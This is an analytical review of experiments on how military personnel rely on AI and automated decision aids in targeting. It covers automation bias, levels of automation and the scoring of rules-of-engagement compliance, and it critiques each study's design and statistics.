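Shereshevsky (2026), one of the study's three investigators, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that people approved strikes more readily on advice from a human intelligence officer than on advice from a decision aid. The gap was wider when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

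The outcome in that account is approval of strikes, not errors. Neither the paper's abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay reports how often anyone approved a strike that they should have refused, or gives a right answer for any scenario. This makes "aversion" hard to establish. Suppose that personnel review 40 proposed strikes, and that a careful reader of the files would approve 30 and refuse 10:

| | Sound strikes approved (of 30) | Unsound strikes approved (of 10) | Approval rate |
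|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals from a human analyst | 27 | 5 | 80% |
| Proposals from an AI, reviewers averse to it | 23 | 5 | 70% |
| Proposals from an AI, reviewers more vigilant | 27 | 1 | 70% |

An experimenter who records only the approval rate cannot tell the two AI cases apart, because the rate falls by 10 points in both. In one, the reviewers reject good targets because a machine found them, while in the other they read the file more carefully and catch four more mistakes.

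A lower approval rate for AI does not rule out automation bias either. The averse reviewers in the example still approve half of the unsound strikes, and they may do so without opening the file. Automation bias concerns whether operators examine the evidence at all, which a preference for human analysts over AI does not show. So the experiment does not settle the dispute over how carefully officers checked Lavender's targets.

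The finding about detailed information has the same ambiguity. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. The extra details may have helped people recognise sound targets, or they may only have made the AI seem more credible, in which case people might also approve more of its mistakes. This needs checking because, in Wright's two convoy experiments, an explanation that cut errors in one made no clear difference in the other.

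Approval also depends on attitudes unrelated to the aid. One of Schneier's readers, summarising the paper's results, writes that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. With 2,015 participants, random assignment should balance such attitudes between the human and AI groups, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. They still make the overall approval rate a poor measure of trust.

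The study remains valuable because its participants were military personnel and the interface resembled one in real use. The investigators began by treating the direction of the result as an open question. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes two possibilities: decision-makers might defer to AI because it seems objective, or they might rely more on people because of concerns about AI's limits and accountability.

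### Pilots choosing between a controller and a drone

A French experiment also compared human and machine advice, and told participants how reliable each was. In *Confiance et biais d’automatisation* (2024), Marchand, Maille and colleagues recruited 37 student military pilots (average age 24) and 37 operational pilots and navigators (average age 38). The operational group had flown real close air support, which means attacking enemies near friendly troops.

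On each of 64 trials, participants read a description of a target and saw two satellite images of different places. One came from a human controller on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. A label gave each source's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants had five seconds to choose an image.

| | Student pilots | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the human when the human was more reliable | 76% | 89% |
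| Chose the human when both were equally reliable | 60% | 71% |
| Chose the human when the AI was more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Both groups mostly chose the more reliable source. When the labels were equal, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the human. The students leaned the same way, but their result could be due to chance (p = 0.07), as could the difference between the groups (p = 0.08). Marchand and colleagues had predicted the opposite for the older group, because some earlier research had found that older and more experienced people relied more on automation.

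The equal-reliability trials do not show harmful aversion, because preferring the controller could not make operators less accurate. Both images fitted the description, and there was no correct answer. The researchers had also matched the images so that neither was more likely to be chosen.

The last row is better evidence. If the labels were accurate, choosing the human when the AI was more reliable was a mistake, and the operational aircrew did this 28% of the time. They made the opposite mistake, choosing the AI when the human was more reliable, 11% of the time. For the students, the figures were 37% and 24%. Some of these choices were probably slips under time pressure, or came from people who thought one image looked more convincing, but slips should be about equally common in both directions. The difference between the two rates, 17 points for the aircrew and 13 for the students, is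 therefore a reasonable estimate of how far they favoured the human against the stated odds.

It is less clear that they were wrong to do so. The aircrew had experience of missions with human controllers, while the drone belonged to a future combat system that they knew only from the instructions. They may have considered its label less trustworthy than the controller's. Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent, but they use the term to mean preferring the machine to a person. Their participants had no other evidence to search, so the experiment could not show whether they would have relied on the AI's output instead of looking for other evidence.

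### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Holbrook and colleagues asked whether people would give up their own answer for an AI's, while the Israeli and French researchers asked whether people preferred an AI's information to a person's. An officer could follow an AI too readily and still follow a human analyst more readily. The aircraft experiments included both kinds of adviser and found only small differences between them. In the nine-country sample, people switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred the algorithm when the advisers were still in testing.

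The four experiments with a first answer can be put on a common scale, the share of disagreements in which people switched:

| | First answers right | Switched when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Drone task, students | 72% | 58% |
| Drone task, online adults | 65% | 67% |
| Aircraft task, nine-country public | 53% in practice | About 46% |
| Aircraft task, West Point cadets | 77% in practice | About 28% |

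(The aircraft figures double the published switching rates, since random advice contradicts half of all first answers, and they combine human and AI advisers.)

Difficulty explains part of this pattern. Within each task, the less accurate group switched more, and people switched more in the harder aircraft rounds. But difficulty does not explain the gap between the tasks, because the students in the drone task were much more accurate than the public in the aircraft task and still switched more often. People's beliefs about their own accuracy probably affect switching more than their actual accuracy does. The students may not have known how well they were doing, because they received no feedback and relied on their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second, whereas the aircraft task began with five rounds of feedback.

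In the drone task, the evidence had vanished by the time the robot spoke, so participants could only weigh their own uncertain opinion against the robot's. The result is therefore a poor guide to how operators behave when they can reopen a file or look up an altitude, but it is more relevant to an officer who receives only a target and a confidence score. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military identification.

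The effect of the stakes is harder to judge. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, and the wider gap for strikes with high collateral damage supports this. The students in the drone task had just seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, but they still sided with the robot in most disagreements. However, they had no safe choice, because they were told that enemies left alive would kill civilians too, whereas a reviewer who doubts a strike that may kill many civilians can refuse it. Earlier experiments on risk also conflict. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Lyons and Stokes, in which 40 people from an air base chose the automated aid more often as the risk rose. They also cite a later experiment by Pearson with students, which found no significant difference between the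 human and the automated aid.

Training could explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public and why the French aircrew favoured the controller more than the students did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training, because the cadets took the test three years after the public and the French groups differed in age as well as experience. Experience may also have taught the two groups different things, with the cadets learning to question advice from any source and the aircrew learning to rely on controllers. Testing the same people before and after a course, with planted errors from both a human and an AI adviser, would show which of these the course had taught.

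## Comparing levels of automation

In those experiments, the machine could only advise. A weapon's designers must decide whether the machine should only supply information, wait for approval before acting, or act unless somebody vetoes it. Researchers compare these options by giving people the same task at different levels of automation and counting how many of the machine's mistakes they catch.

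### Changing the level and nothing else

A computer's level on the ten-step scale is separate from its *stage*, the part of the job it does: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out. Patriot, for example, can have a high level for identifying aircraft and a lower one for firing. Some researchers combine level and stage as the *degree of automation*, which rises when a computer gains authority at one stage or takes over a later one. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) uses the term this way.

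An experiment comparing approval (level 5) with a veto (level 6) should change only what happens if the operator does nothing. The display, the difficulty of the aircraft, the number of planted errors and the time to respond should be the same at both levels. It helps if each person works at both levels, in varied order, because people differ a great deal in how much they check.

Timing can confound comparisons between levels of automation. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others in which people checked an aid's diagnoses for longer when it would carry out the repair automatically unless they vetoed it. The aid always waited for a fixed period before acting, so people could not save time by checking less. They may have checked for longer because of this wait, rather than because they were more careful with a more powerful machine.

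A higher total score at level 6 than at level 5 may not reflect anything the operator did. If the computer makes the right decision about 90 of 100 approaching objects, an operator who does nothing at level 6 still gets 90 right. At level 5 the same operator never fires, and so gets only the friendly aircraft right. The experimenter should therefore report how many of the computer's ten wrong decisions the operator stopped, and how many of its 90 right ones.

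### Redirecting a missile in flight

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could send to a new target after launch. A computer could easily rule out missiles with too little fuel or the wrong warhead. It was less clear whether it should also recommend one of the rest. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested this with paper prototypes on 64 engineering students. (They had recruited 70, but six did poorly on a quiz about the symbols.)

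Each student received a printed grid of missiles and targets. For a newly discovered target, the grid marked the missiles that could reach it and the time left to redirect each one. This filtered list is level 3 on the ten-step scale. Another version, at level 4, added circles shaded from white to black to rank those missiles by how well they suited the target. Cummings and Guerlain place the two versions at levels 1 and 2 because they apply the scale only to the final choice and rate the filtering separately, at level 7.

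The students made one decision with each version while classmates timed them with stopwatches. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the computer's algorithm could not take into account intelligence that they had.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking than without it, but their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). The accuracy comparison combines correct and incorrect recommendations. Students given a correct recommendation generally chose the correct missile, and those given an incorrect one made more errors (p = 0.024).

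That last figure is only a rough guide, because Cummings and Guerlain used a test for paired answers, but different students received the right and wrong recommendations. The wrong recommendation also came with an extra piece of intelligence to consider, so the problem may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain do not report how often students solved that version without a ranking, and some of the errors might have happened anyway.

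The next prototype kept the filter but not the ranking, which was to be reconsidered after tests of a more realistic version. This was a sensible precaution for a new weapon that nobody had experience operating. But half of the recommendations in the test were wrong, so the overall accuracy would be a poor guide to an aid that is wrong one time in 50.

### Wrong information and wrong advice

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared stages of automation as well as levels. Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units in a "sensor-to-shooter" task, much as in the later genotype study. One aid only supplied information. Three others gave increasingly specific advice about the decision, up to a single best choice. The researchers tested each aid at a higher and a lower reliability.

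All four aids helped when they were right. With the less reliable aids, wrong information and wrong advice both reduced accuracy. With the usually reliable aids, wrong advice reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. One plausible explanation is that people given only information still have to compare the options and so may notice a mistake, while people given a recommendation can accept it without comparing anything.

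Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who tested how pilots handled ice forming on an aircraft in flight. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also gave instructions for dealing with it. When the information was wrong, pilots performed worse with either aid than with none, and worst with the aid that gave instructions.

Manzey and colleagues' own experiment seems to contradict this. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system and repaired its faults. One group of 14 worked by hand throughout. A second group had an aid that diagnosed each fault, a third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that carried out those actions once the student approved. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid made a wrong one.

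| Aid | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, recommendations and automatic repair after approval | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Only one of the 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. Having an aid therefore made the error more likely, but the type of aid made no significant difference. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the risk of a commission error does not depend on the degree of automation.

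The experiment was too small to establish that. If the true rates were 36% and 50%, researchers would need about 185 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The aids in all three groups also gave the same wrong diagnosis and differed only in what they did next, whereas Rovira and colleagues varied the wrong advice itself. How complete the wrong advice is may therefore matter more than what the machine does after the operator accepts it.

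The students with automatic repair did, however, accept diagnoses faster, in about 21 seconds compared with 28 in the other aided groups, and they skipped more of the checks on the most complicated faults. When they had to work by hand again at the end, they controlled the system slightly worse than at the start, while the other aided groups had improved. A weapon crew that has worked for months at a high level of automation might have similar trouble taking over.

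Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. To find out why they still followed it, Manzey and colleagues ran another experiment with 88 students and the most automated aid, and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis. In this experiment, 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked everything, and four had looked at the right readings but could not report them correctly. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway, which Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias.

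In the same experiment, 9 of 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of 44 who had seen it make one earlier mistake. Showing operators a failure during training may therefore help more than changing the level of automation, though no experiment here compares the two directly.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined 18 experiments, and its findings support Rovira and colleagues' result. Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but worsened performance when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For a targeting aid, that is roughly the step from describing a building to recommending a strike on it.

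### Who releases the weapon

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) compared manual targeting with two levels of automation. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator kept to a course, corrected faulty lights and gauges, and attacked ground targets. In some trials they did everything by hand. In others, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot fired (level 5). In the rest, the computer also fired, without any input from the pilot (level 7 or above).

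The pilots kept to their course best when the computer did all of the targeting and worst when they did it themselves, but they corrected the lights and gauges faster when they released the weapon themselves (3.3 seconds compared with 3.8). The paper gives an average course error of 1.19 by hand and 1.37 with automation, which would mean that automation made course-keeping worse. These two numbers are probably swapped, because the paper's other results and its conclusions are consistent with automation having helped.

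Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. These results support that conclusion only weakly, because keeping control saved half a second on one task and made the pilots slightly less accurate on another. It would be more useful to know whether the pilots stopped bad shots. The computer chose the wrong weapon once in each automated trial, but when it also fired, the pilots could only report afterwards how many targets it had destroyed correctly. All but one noticed the mistake, helped by knowing that they would be asked, though in a real attack they would have noticed too late.

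Workload ratings did not differ between the conditions. Hancock suggests this may be because the automated trials lasted six minutes and the manual ones lasted four, and people tend to report more workload after a longer task.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, included a veto. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy a list of targets at set times. The drones flew themselves at every level, and help with navigation stayed the same, so the researchers varied only the help with scheduling and firing:

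- **Level 1:** a table of times for each drone.
- **Level 2:** a coloured timeline with the same information.
- **Level 4:** the timeline, with busy periods highlighted and changes suggested.
- **Level 6:** the timeline, with automatic arming and firing unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Three people used each version, in one quiet and one busy session. Messages during the sessions cancelled some targets. Operators fired on a cancelled target, or let the computer do so, once in the quiet sessions and seven times in the busy ones.

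Cummings and Mitchell suggest that operators at level 6 showed automation bias, because more cancelled targets were hit at that level than at levels 2 and 4. But *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller report on the same experiment, states that level 1 had the most such errors. Automation bias cannot explain those errors, because operators at level 1 fired every weapon themselves. There were only eight errors in total, and the differences between levels could easily be due to chance (p = 0.88).

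Overall scores were lowest at level 4 in the busy sessions. Operators saw problems highlighted far in advance and tried to rearrange the whole schedule, often while a drone needed attention. The low scores were probably due to the highlighting, which the other versions did not have, rather than to the computer's authority. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the result may be specific to their design.

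The two measures of workload also disagreed. Scores on a shortened NASA-TLX did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.78), but operators at level 1 took longer to answer text messages than those at levels 2 and 4. With three people per level, one person who tends to give high ratings could hide a real difference, so the ratings are poor evidence that the levels were equally demanding.

At every level of automation, most of the drones' lost time was due to the operator not noticing that one of them needed attention. This accounted for 63% of the delays in the quiet sessions and 72% in the busy ones.

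### Drones that label their own targets

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) tested the same people at every level of automation, which removes much of the effect of individual differences. They analysed results from 41 people, who each supervised four simulated surveillance drones on four five-minute missions. The drones photographed soldiers and other possible targets, and the operator or the automation had to label each one as friendly, enemy or neutral.

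In the "manual" condition, the person chose every label. In "advice", a drone suggested a label in a message (level 4). In "consent", the drone filled in the label and the person clicked to confirm it (level 5). In "veto", the drone recorded the label immediately and the person could change it afterwards, though a missile strike could not be reversed this way. Despite its name, this condition is closer to level 7 than level 6, because the drone did not wait for a possible veto before recording the label.

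People labelled more targets correctly with consent or veto than with manual or advice. They also reported less stress and gave lower NASA-TLX ratings. Advice was no better than manual on any of these measures. Advice and consent provided the same label, so consent probably helped by saving people the work of entering it.

The higher accuracy is less impressive than it seems. On each mission with labelling help, the drones mislabelled two of the 24 targets they found. A person who did nothing in the veto condition would therefore have had 22 of the 24 right, whereas in the manual condition every target left unlabelled counted against them.

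The mislabelled targets are a better test of supervision, and people corrected fewer of them as the level of automation rose. Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent, partly because they say people corrected the most mistakes with it, but their own results appear to show more corrections with advice. Consent may still be a reasonable compromise for surveillance, where it reduced workload and an officer can review the labels later. The missed corrections would matter more for a weapon.

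At the end of each mission, people had to choose a safe route for a convoy. Four of the 41 chose wrongly in the manual condition, none with advice, one with consent and two with veto. There were too few errors to rank the levels.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.26). Rebensky and colleagues also counted the photographs people took by hand, treating them as a sign of distrust. People took the most photographs in the advice and consent conditions. But they also took photographs to record targets the drones had missed, and they found more of those targets in these two conditions. The photographs may therefore be a sign that people were paying attention, regardless of whether they trusted the drones.

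The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or photograph counts were far from the average. Excluding outliers is common, but in a study of trust it can remove the people who trust the machine far too much or too little.

### When operators choose the level

Operators can sometimes choose how much of a task to automate. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied this choice in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, in which 16 people assigned missiles to missions. They could make the assignments by hand or press a button for a computer-generated plan. The computer's plan always met the fixed rules, such as using the right type of warhead, but was usually not the best possible.

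Participants had five minutes for each of two scenarios. In one, a new order reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, which left 90 seconds to revise the plan. The odds of calling on the automation more often were about twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). The quality of the final plans did not differ significantly.

Boussemart and colleagues attribute the increase to time pressure, but the new order also gave people a second plan to make. Someone who always pressed the button once per plan would have pressed it twice, regardless of the time left. Sending the new order in both scenarios and varying only the time left could have separated these explanations.

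Not everyone turned to the automation under pressure. Several people said afterwards that they should have used it after the order changed but had been too rushed to think of it. Others refused to use an algorithm they did not know. The best score under pressure came from someone who accepted the computer's plan and then improved part of it. An experiment that assigns each operator a fixed level of automation cannot record these choices, so its results may not apply to a crew that can switch modes during an attack.

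### The results side by side

The strike-planning study is not in this table because it did not compare fixed levels.

| Study | Levels compared | Accuracy with a correct aid | Accuracy with a wrong aid | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk grid | 3, 4 | Generally right at level 4 | More errors at level 4 | | |
| Sensor-to-shooter task | Information, and three levels of decision advice | Improved with all four | Fell more with decision advice if the aid was usually right | Rated | Rated |
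| Life-support system | Diagnosis, added recommendations, added automatic repair | About 100% with all three; 91% by hand | 57%, 50% and 64%; 93% by hand | Fell most with automatic repair | |
| Cockpit targeting | By hand, 5, 7 or above | Near the maximum | | No significant difference | |
| Strike drones | 1, 2, 4, 6 | Overall score lowest at 4 when busy | No significant difference in shots at cancelled targets | No difference in ratings; slower replies at 1 | |
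| Surveillance drones | Manual, 4, 5, 7 | Higher at 5 and 7, with right and wrong labels combined | Fewer corrections as the level rose | Lower at 5 and 7 | No significant difference in ratings |

The workload results mostly agree with the 2014 meta-analysis that people tend to find the work easier when the machine does more. The results for cases where the aid was wrong are harder to combine, because the error was a bad recommendation in some studies, a bad diagnosis in one and a failure to act on a cancelled order in another.

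No study in the table directly compares Patriot's two modes to see whether a crew stops more bad shots when it must approve each launch or when it can only veto one. The surveillance study comes closest, but its operators could take their time correcting the machine after it had acted. A direct test would use the same wrong identifications in both modes, give crews the same ten seconds to respond, and count both the friendly aircraft they shot down and the missiles they let through.

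## Scoring compliance with rules of engagement

An operator can identify a target correctly and still break the rules by firing at it. Where civilians carry rifles, for example, an aid may correctly label someone "armed", but that does not determine whether the operator may shoot. An experiment on *ROE compliance*, the share of shoot and no-shoot decisions that match the rules given to the operator, therefore has to specify when the operator may fire as well as what the target is.

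### From a rule to a score

The researcher states the rule to participants and checks that they understand it, because otherwise a wrong shot may only mean that someone misread the briefing. Before anyone takes part, the researcher also sets the correct decision for every scene, ideally with military lawyers who have not seen the aid's recommendations.

Participants can err by firing when the rules forbid it (called an unlawful shot here, although rules of engagement can be stricter than the law) or by failing to fire when the rules authorise it. The two errors harm different people, so they need separate counts. An operator who holds fire may also have let colleagues down without breaking a rule, if the rule permits force but doesn't require it.

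A shooting drill in *Examining cognition in action* had 25 armed targets and 5 unarmed people, each visible for one second. Suppose that two soldiers get these results:

| | Armed targets shot (of 25) | Unarmed people spared (of 5) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier A | 25 | 0 | 83% |
| Soldier B | 20 | 5 | 83% |

Soldier A shot everyone who appeared and soldier B shot nobody unlawfully, but their overall accuracy is the same. To distinguish such cases, the researchers scored armed and unarmed trials separately and used the unarmed trials as their main result. Because there were only five unarmed trials, each mistake lowers a soldier's score by 20 percentage points.

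### What a fixed answer leaves out

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) lists four principles for the use of force in war. Distinction forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. Proportionality requires commanders to weigh the civilian harm they expect against the value of the military objective. Necessity limits force to what achieves a military advantage, and humanity rules out inhumane weapons and methods. A simulated scene with one person, either armed or unarmed, tests only whether the operator complies with distinction.

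Proportionality is hard to score because competent officers can disagree about how much civilian harm an objective justifies, but researchers can measure whether advice changes people's answers. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose between five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

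With groups this small, the true difference between robots and people could be about 25 percentage points either way, so the near-identical rates do not establish that they are equally persuasive. The study also had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The result measures influence rather than compliance, because no option was correct.

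Scenes with ambiguous intent are also hard to score. Someone walking towards a checkpoint with a rifle on their shoulder could be an attacker, a guard or a farmer. Researchers can have several legal advisers judge each scene independently, then score only the scenes on which the advisers agree and report the disputed ones separately.

### Eighty-one cadets and a remote gun

The most direct test of how AI affects compliance with rules of engagement comes from the Australian Defence Force Academy. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked whether labels like those from a target-recognition system would help 81 officer cadets make lawful decisions. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the same experiment at greater length.

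Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to fire. According to the briefing, civilians in the area carried weapons, and this alone did not make them a threat. The cadets could open fire only after "positive identification of hostile intent".

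The two scenes had 12 versions each, and each cadet saw six versions of each scene. In the cabin scene, someone in military or civilian clothes, carrying a rifle or a camera, came out of a cabin and approached a friendly soldier. In the walking scene, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The researchers added labels to the film themselves. A third of the versions had correct labels, a third had wrong ones and a third had none.

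The researchers scored a cadet as correct for shooting anyone with a rifle or gun and for sparing anyone with a camera or phone. A cadet could therefore get full marks by shooting everyone who was armed, although the briefing had ruled that out. Testing the stated rule would have required armed people who posed no threat. The main analysis also ignored when cadets fired, so a cadet who shot someone with a rifle before that person did anything hostile would have been scored as correct.

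The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels made no apparent difference to them. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. Overall accuracy was 77.6% with clear footage and 69.4% with blurred footage. Blurring may not explain the whole drop, because the second group included 12 second-year cadets and the first had none. Fewer of the second group had taken the military ethics course, although more of them had experience with similar scenarios.

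### Rifles, cameras and a misread percentage

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either scene or either round. The object the person carried had a very large effect in the cabin scene. Dobos and colleagues fitted a *logit model*, which adds up a coefficient for each feature of a clip to get a number *z* and converts it into the chance of a correct decision:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

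In the clear cabin scene, the starting value was 0.84 and the coefficient for the object was −1.72, which the model subtracts for a rifle and adds for a camera. With the other features at their average, *z* is 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56 for a rifle, or 93% correct. For a camera it is 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88, or 29% correct. The same calculation for the other clips gives:

| Scene | Armed person shot | Unarmed person spared |
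|---|---|---|
| Cabin, clear | 93% | 29% |
| Cabin, blurred | 82% | 14% |
| Walking, clear | 96% | 94% |
| Walking, blurred | 98% | 87% |

These figures fit the published results. For example, the two percentages for the clear cabin scene average 61%, and the cadets decided correctly 61.1% of the time in that scene. The cadets therefore shot the person with the camera about 71% of the time in clear footage and 86% of the time in blurred footage.

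The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape, which is plausible because cadets rarely shot anyone holding a phone. If they are right, most of these shots came from cadets who thought they were obeying the rule. Cadets were usually confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong. Asking them after each clip what the person was holding would have separated those who mistook the camera for a weapon from any who recognised it and fired anyway. The result also depends on a single prop, so it is weak evidence about cameras in general.

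Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the cadets as hesitant to fire. They report that in the clear round, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Those figures cannot be right if half of the clips called for each decision, as the design implies, because they would average 82.5% instead of 77.6%. They do fit if they describe the cadets' own choices, so that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of shots were. The caption on the researchers' chart supports this reading, since it says that the chart divides the results by the participants' decisions. The errors then come to roughly:

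| | Clear round (648 decisions) | Blurred round (324 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful shots | 137 | 86 |
| Failures to fire | 8 | 13 |

More than nine in ten errors in the clear round were unlawful shots rather than hesitancy. The 77.6% figure alone does not show this.

The effect of gender is also unclear. In the clear walking scene, cadets decided correctly about 97% of the time when the person they faced was a man and 92% when it was a woman. The model predicts only whether a decision was correct, so it cannot show whether the extra errors came from sparing armed women or shooting unarmed ones.

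### What the labels might have done

The labels could still have had a large effect. Each coefficient compares one label condition with the average of all three, so the three coefficients add up to zero. In the clear cabin scene they were 0.00 for correct labels and 0.14 for no labels, which leaves −0.14 for wrong labels. The gap between correct and wrong labels is 0.14. If the three conditions were equally common, its standard error is about √3 × 0.21, or 0.36, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.57 to 0.85.

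The next table converts these intervals into the share of unarmed people cadets spared. The last column holds the wrong-label figure fixed and applies the whole interval to it.

| Unarmed person | Spared with a wrong label | Spared with a correct label | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, clear | 27% | 29% | 17–46% |
| Camera, blurred | 20% | 16% | 6–34% |
| Phone, clear | 92% | 96% | 86–99% |
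| Phone, blurred | 87% | 83% | 56–95% |

So the experiment could not rule out that correct labels raised the share of camera-holders spared in clear footage from 27% to 46%, which would have prevented about a quarter of the unlawful shots at them. It could not rule out a harmful effect either. The model also assumes that labels have the same effect for armed and unarmed people. Cadets already shot nearly everyone with a rifle, so any benefit may have been limited to the camera clips, and averaging over the rifle and camera clips would partly hide it.

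(The longer report has a table that gives the wrong direction for one of these effects. It lists correct labels as raising accuracy in a blurred rifle clip from 87% to 90%, but the coefficients imply a fall to 84%. The researchers seem to have calculated the change as if there were only two label conditions.)

Dobos and colleagues conclude more cautiously that AI labels may not always influence decisions. They suggest that the cadets distrusted the labels because the briefing had warned that the labels could be wrong. Every cadet received that warning, so the experiment cannot test this explanation. A warning is also probably not enough to create distrust, because people in Holbrook and colleagues' drone task heard a similar one and still mostly deferred to the robot.

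They also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. This fits the contrast with the drone task better, because the cadets could still see the evidence when they decided, unlike Holbrook's participants. If this explanation is correct, blurring the footage should have made the labels more influential. More cadets reported in the blurred round that labels had affected them, but their decisions do not clearly show a stronger effect, and 27 people are too few to rule one out.

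The simplest explanation is that the labels provided no information, since there were only two possible answers and the labels were wrong half the time. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, which was sensible. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that cadets can disregard a bad aid when they have 20 seconds and can see the target, but poor evidence about an aid that is nearly always right. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend testing one that is right 80% of the time.

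### Orders from a person, a robot and a computer

The machine in the Australian experiment only labelled objects, but a machine could also relay or issue the order to fire. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement orders from a person, a small humanoid robot and a computer voice. The participants were five students, five officer trainees and only four serving soldiers. Each completed 54 trials, 18 per source, and had 20 seconds in each to decide whether to fire at targets such as armed robots and drones. The researchers warned them that orders could be wrong and told them to use their own judgement.

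Participants identified 98% to 100% of the enemies correctly whichever source gave the orders, and correctly decided whether to fire 93% to 97% of the time. Soldiers averaged 17.3 correct decisions out of 18 and students 16.8. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026) but small, at half a decision.

Soldiers and officer trainees waited to hear the whole order before they fired. The students ignored the orders, except for one who listened to a full order when unsure. The students still got about 93% right, so the orders can't have added much to what was on the screen. Some soldiers said aloud that they should not shoot and then shot anyway, and one fired on an unarmed enemy.

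These observations suggest that military training makes people more attentive to orders, including wrong ones, but the paper does not count the wrong orders each group obeyed or the right ones it refused. Without those counts, readers cannot tell whether this attentiveness helped or hurt the soldiers. In one scenario, the technology issued an order to fire a heavy machine gun with friendly troops nearby, and the trained participants recognised that they should not.

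Workload is harder to interpret. Average NASA-TLX scores were between 20 and 27 for the three sources of orders, and Camacho and colleagues report no significant difference. In the abstract they rank workload highest for human orders and lowest for robot orders, but in part of the results section they reverse this ranking. The frustration ratings are clearer, at 12 for the human, 13 for the robot and 18 for the computer voice. The students reported the most workload and the soldiers the least.

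The researchers also measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them, with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique questionnaire. The average score was 17.9 with the robot and 15.6 with the computer. The overall test across the three sources was only just significant (p = 0.046). The follow-up comparison gave p < 0.001, but its test values match a test of whether each average differs from zero, which does not compare the two sources. Like the NASA-TLX, the questionnaire relies on people's own judgment, so a participant who confidently misunderstood the scene could still score highly.

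### Autonomy and broken rules

Very few experiments vary how much authority the machine has and also count broken rules. Among the weapons experiments, the strike-drone study by Cummings and Mitchell comes closest, since firing at a cancelled target violated an order. However, there were too few such errors to compare levels of authority. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which people checked an agent's drone plans for violations of the mission's constraints. This is a good way to score rule-following, but the review concerns how much an agent explains rather than how much authority it has.

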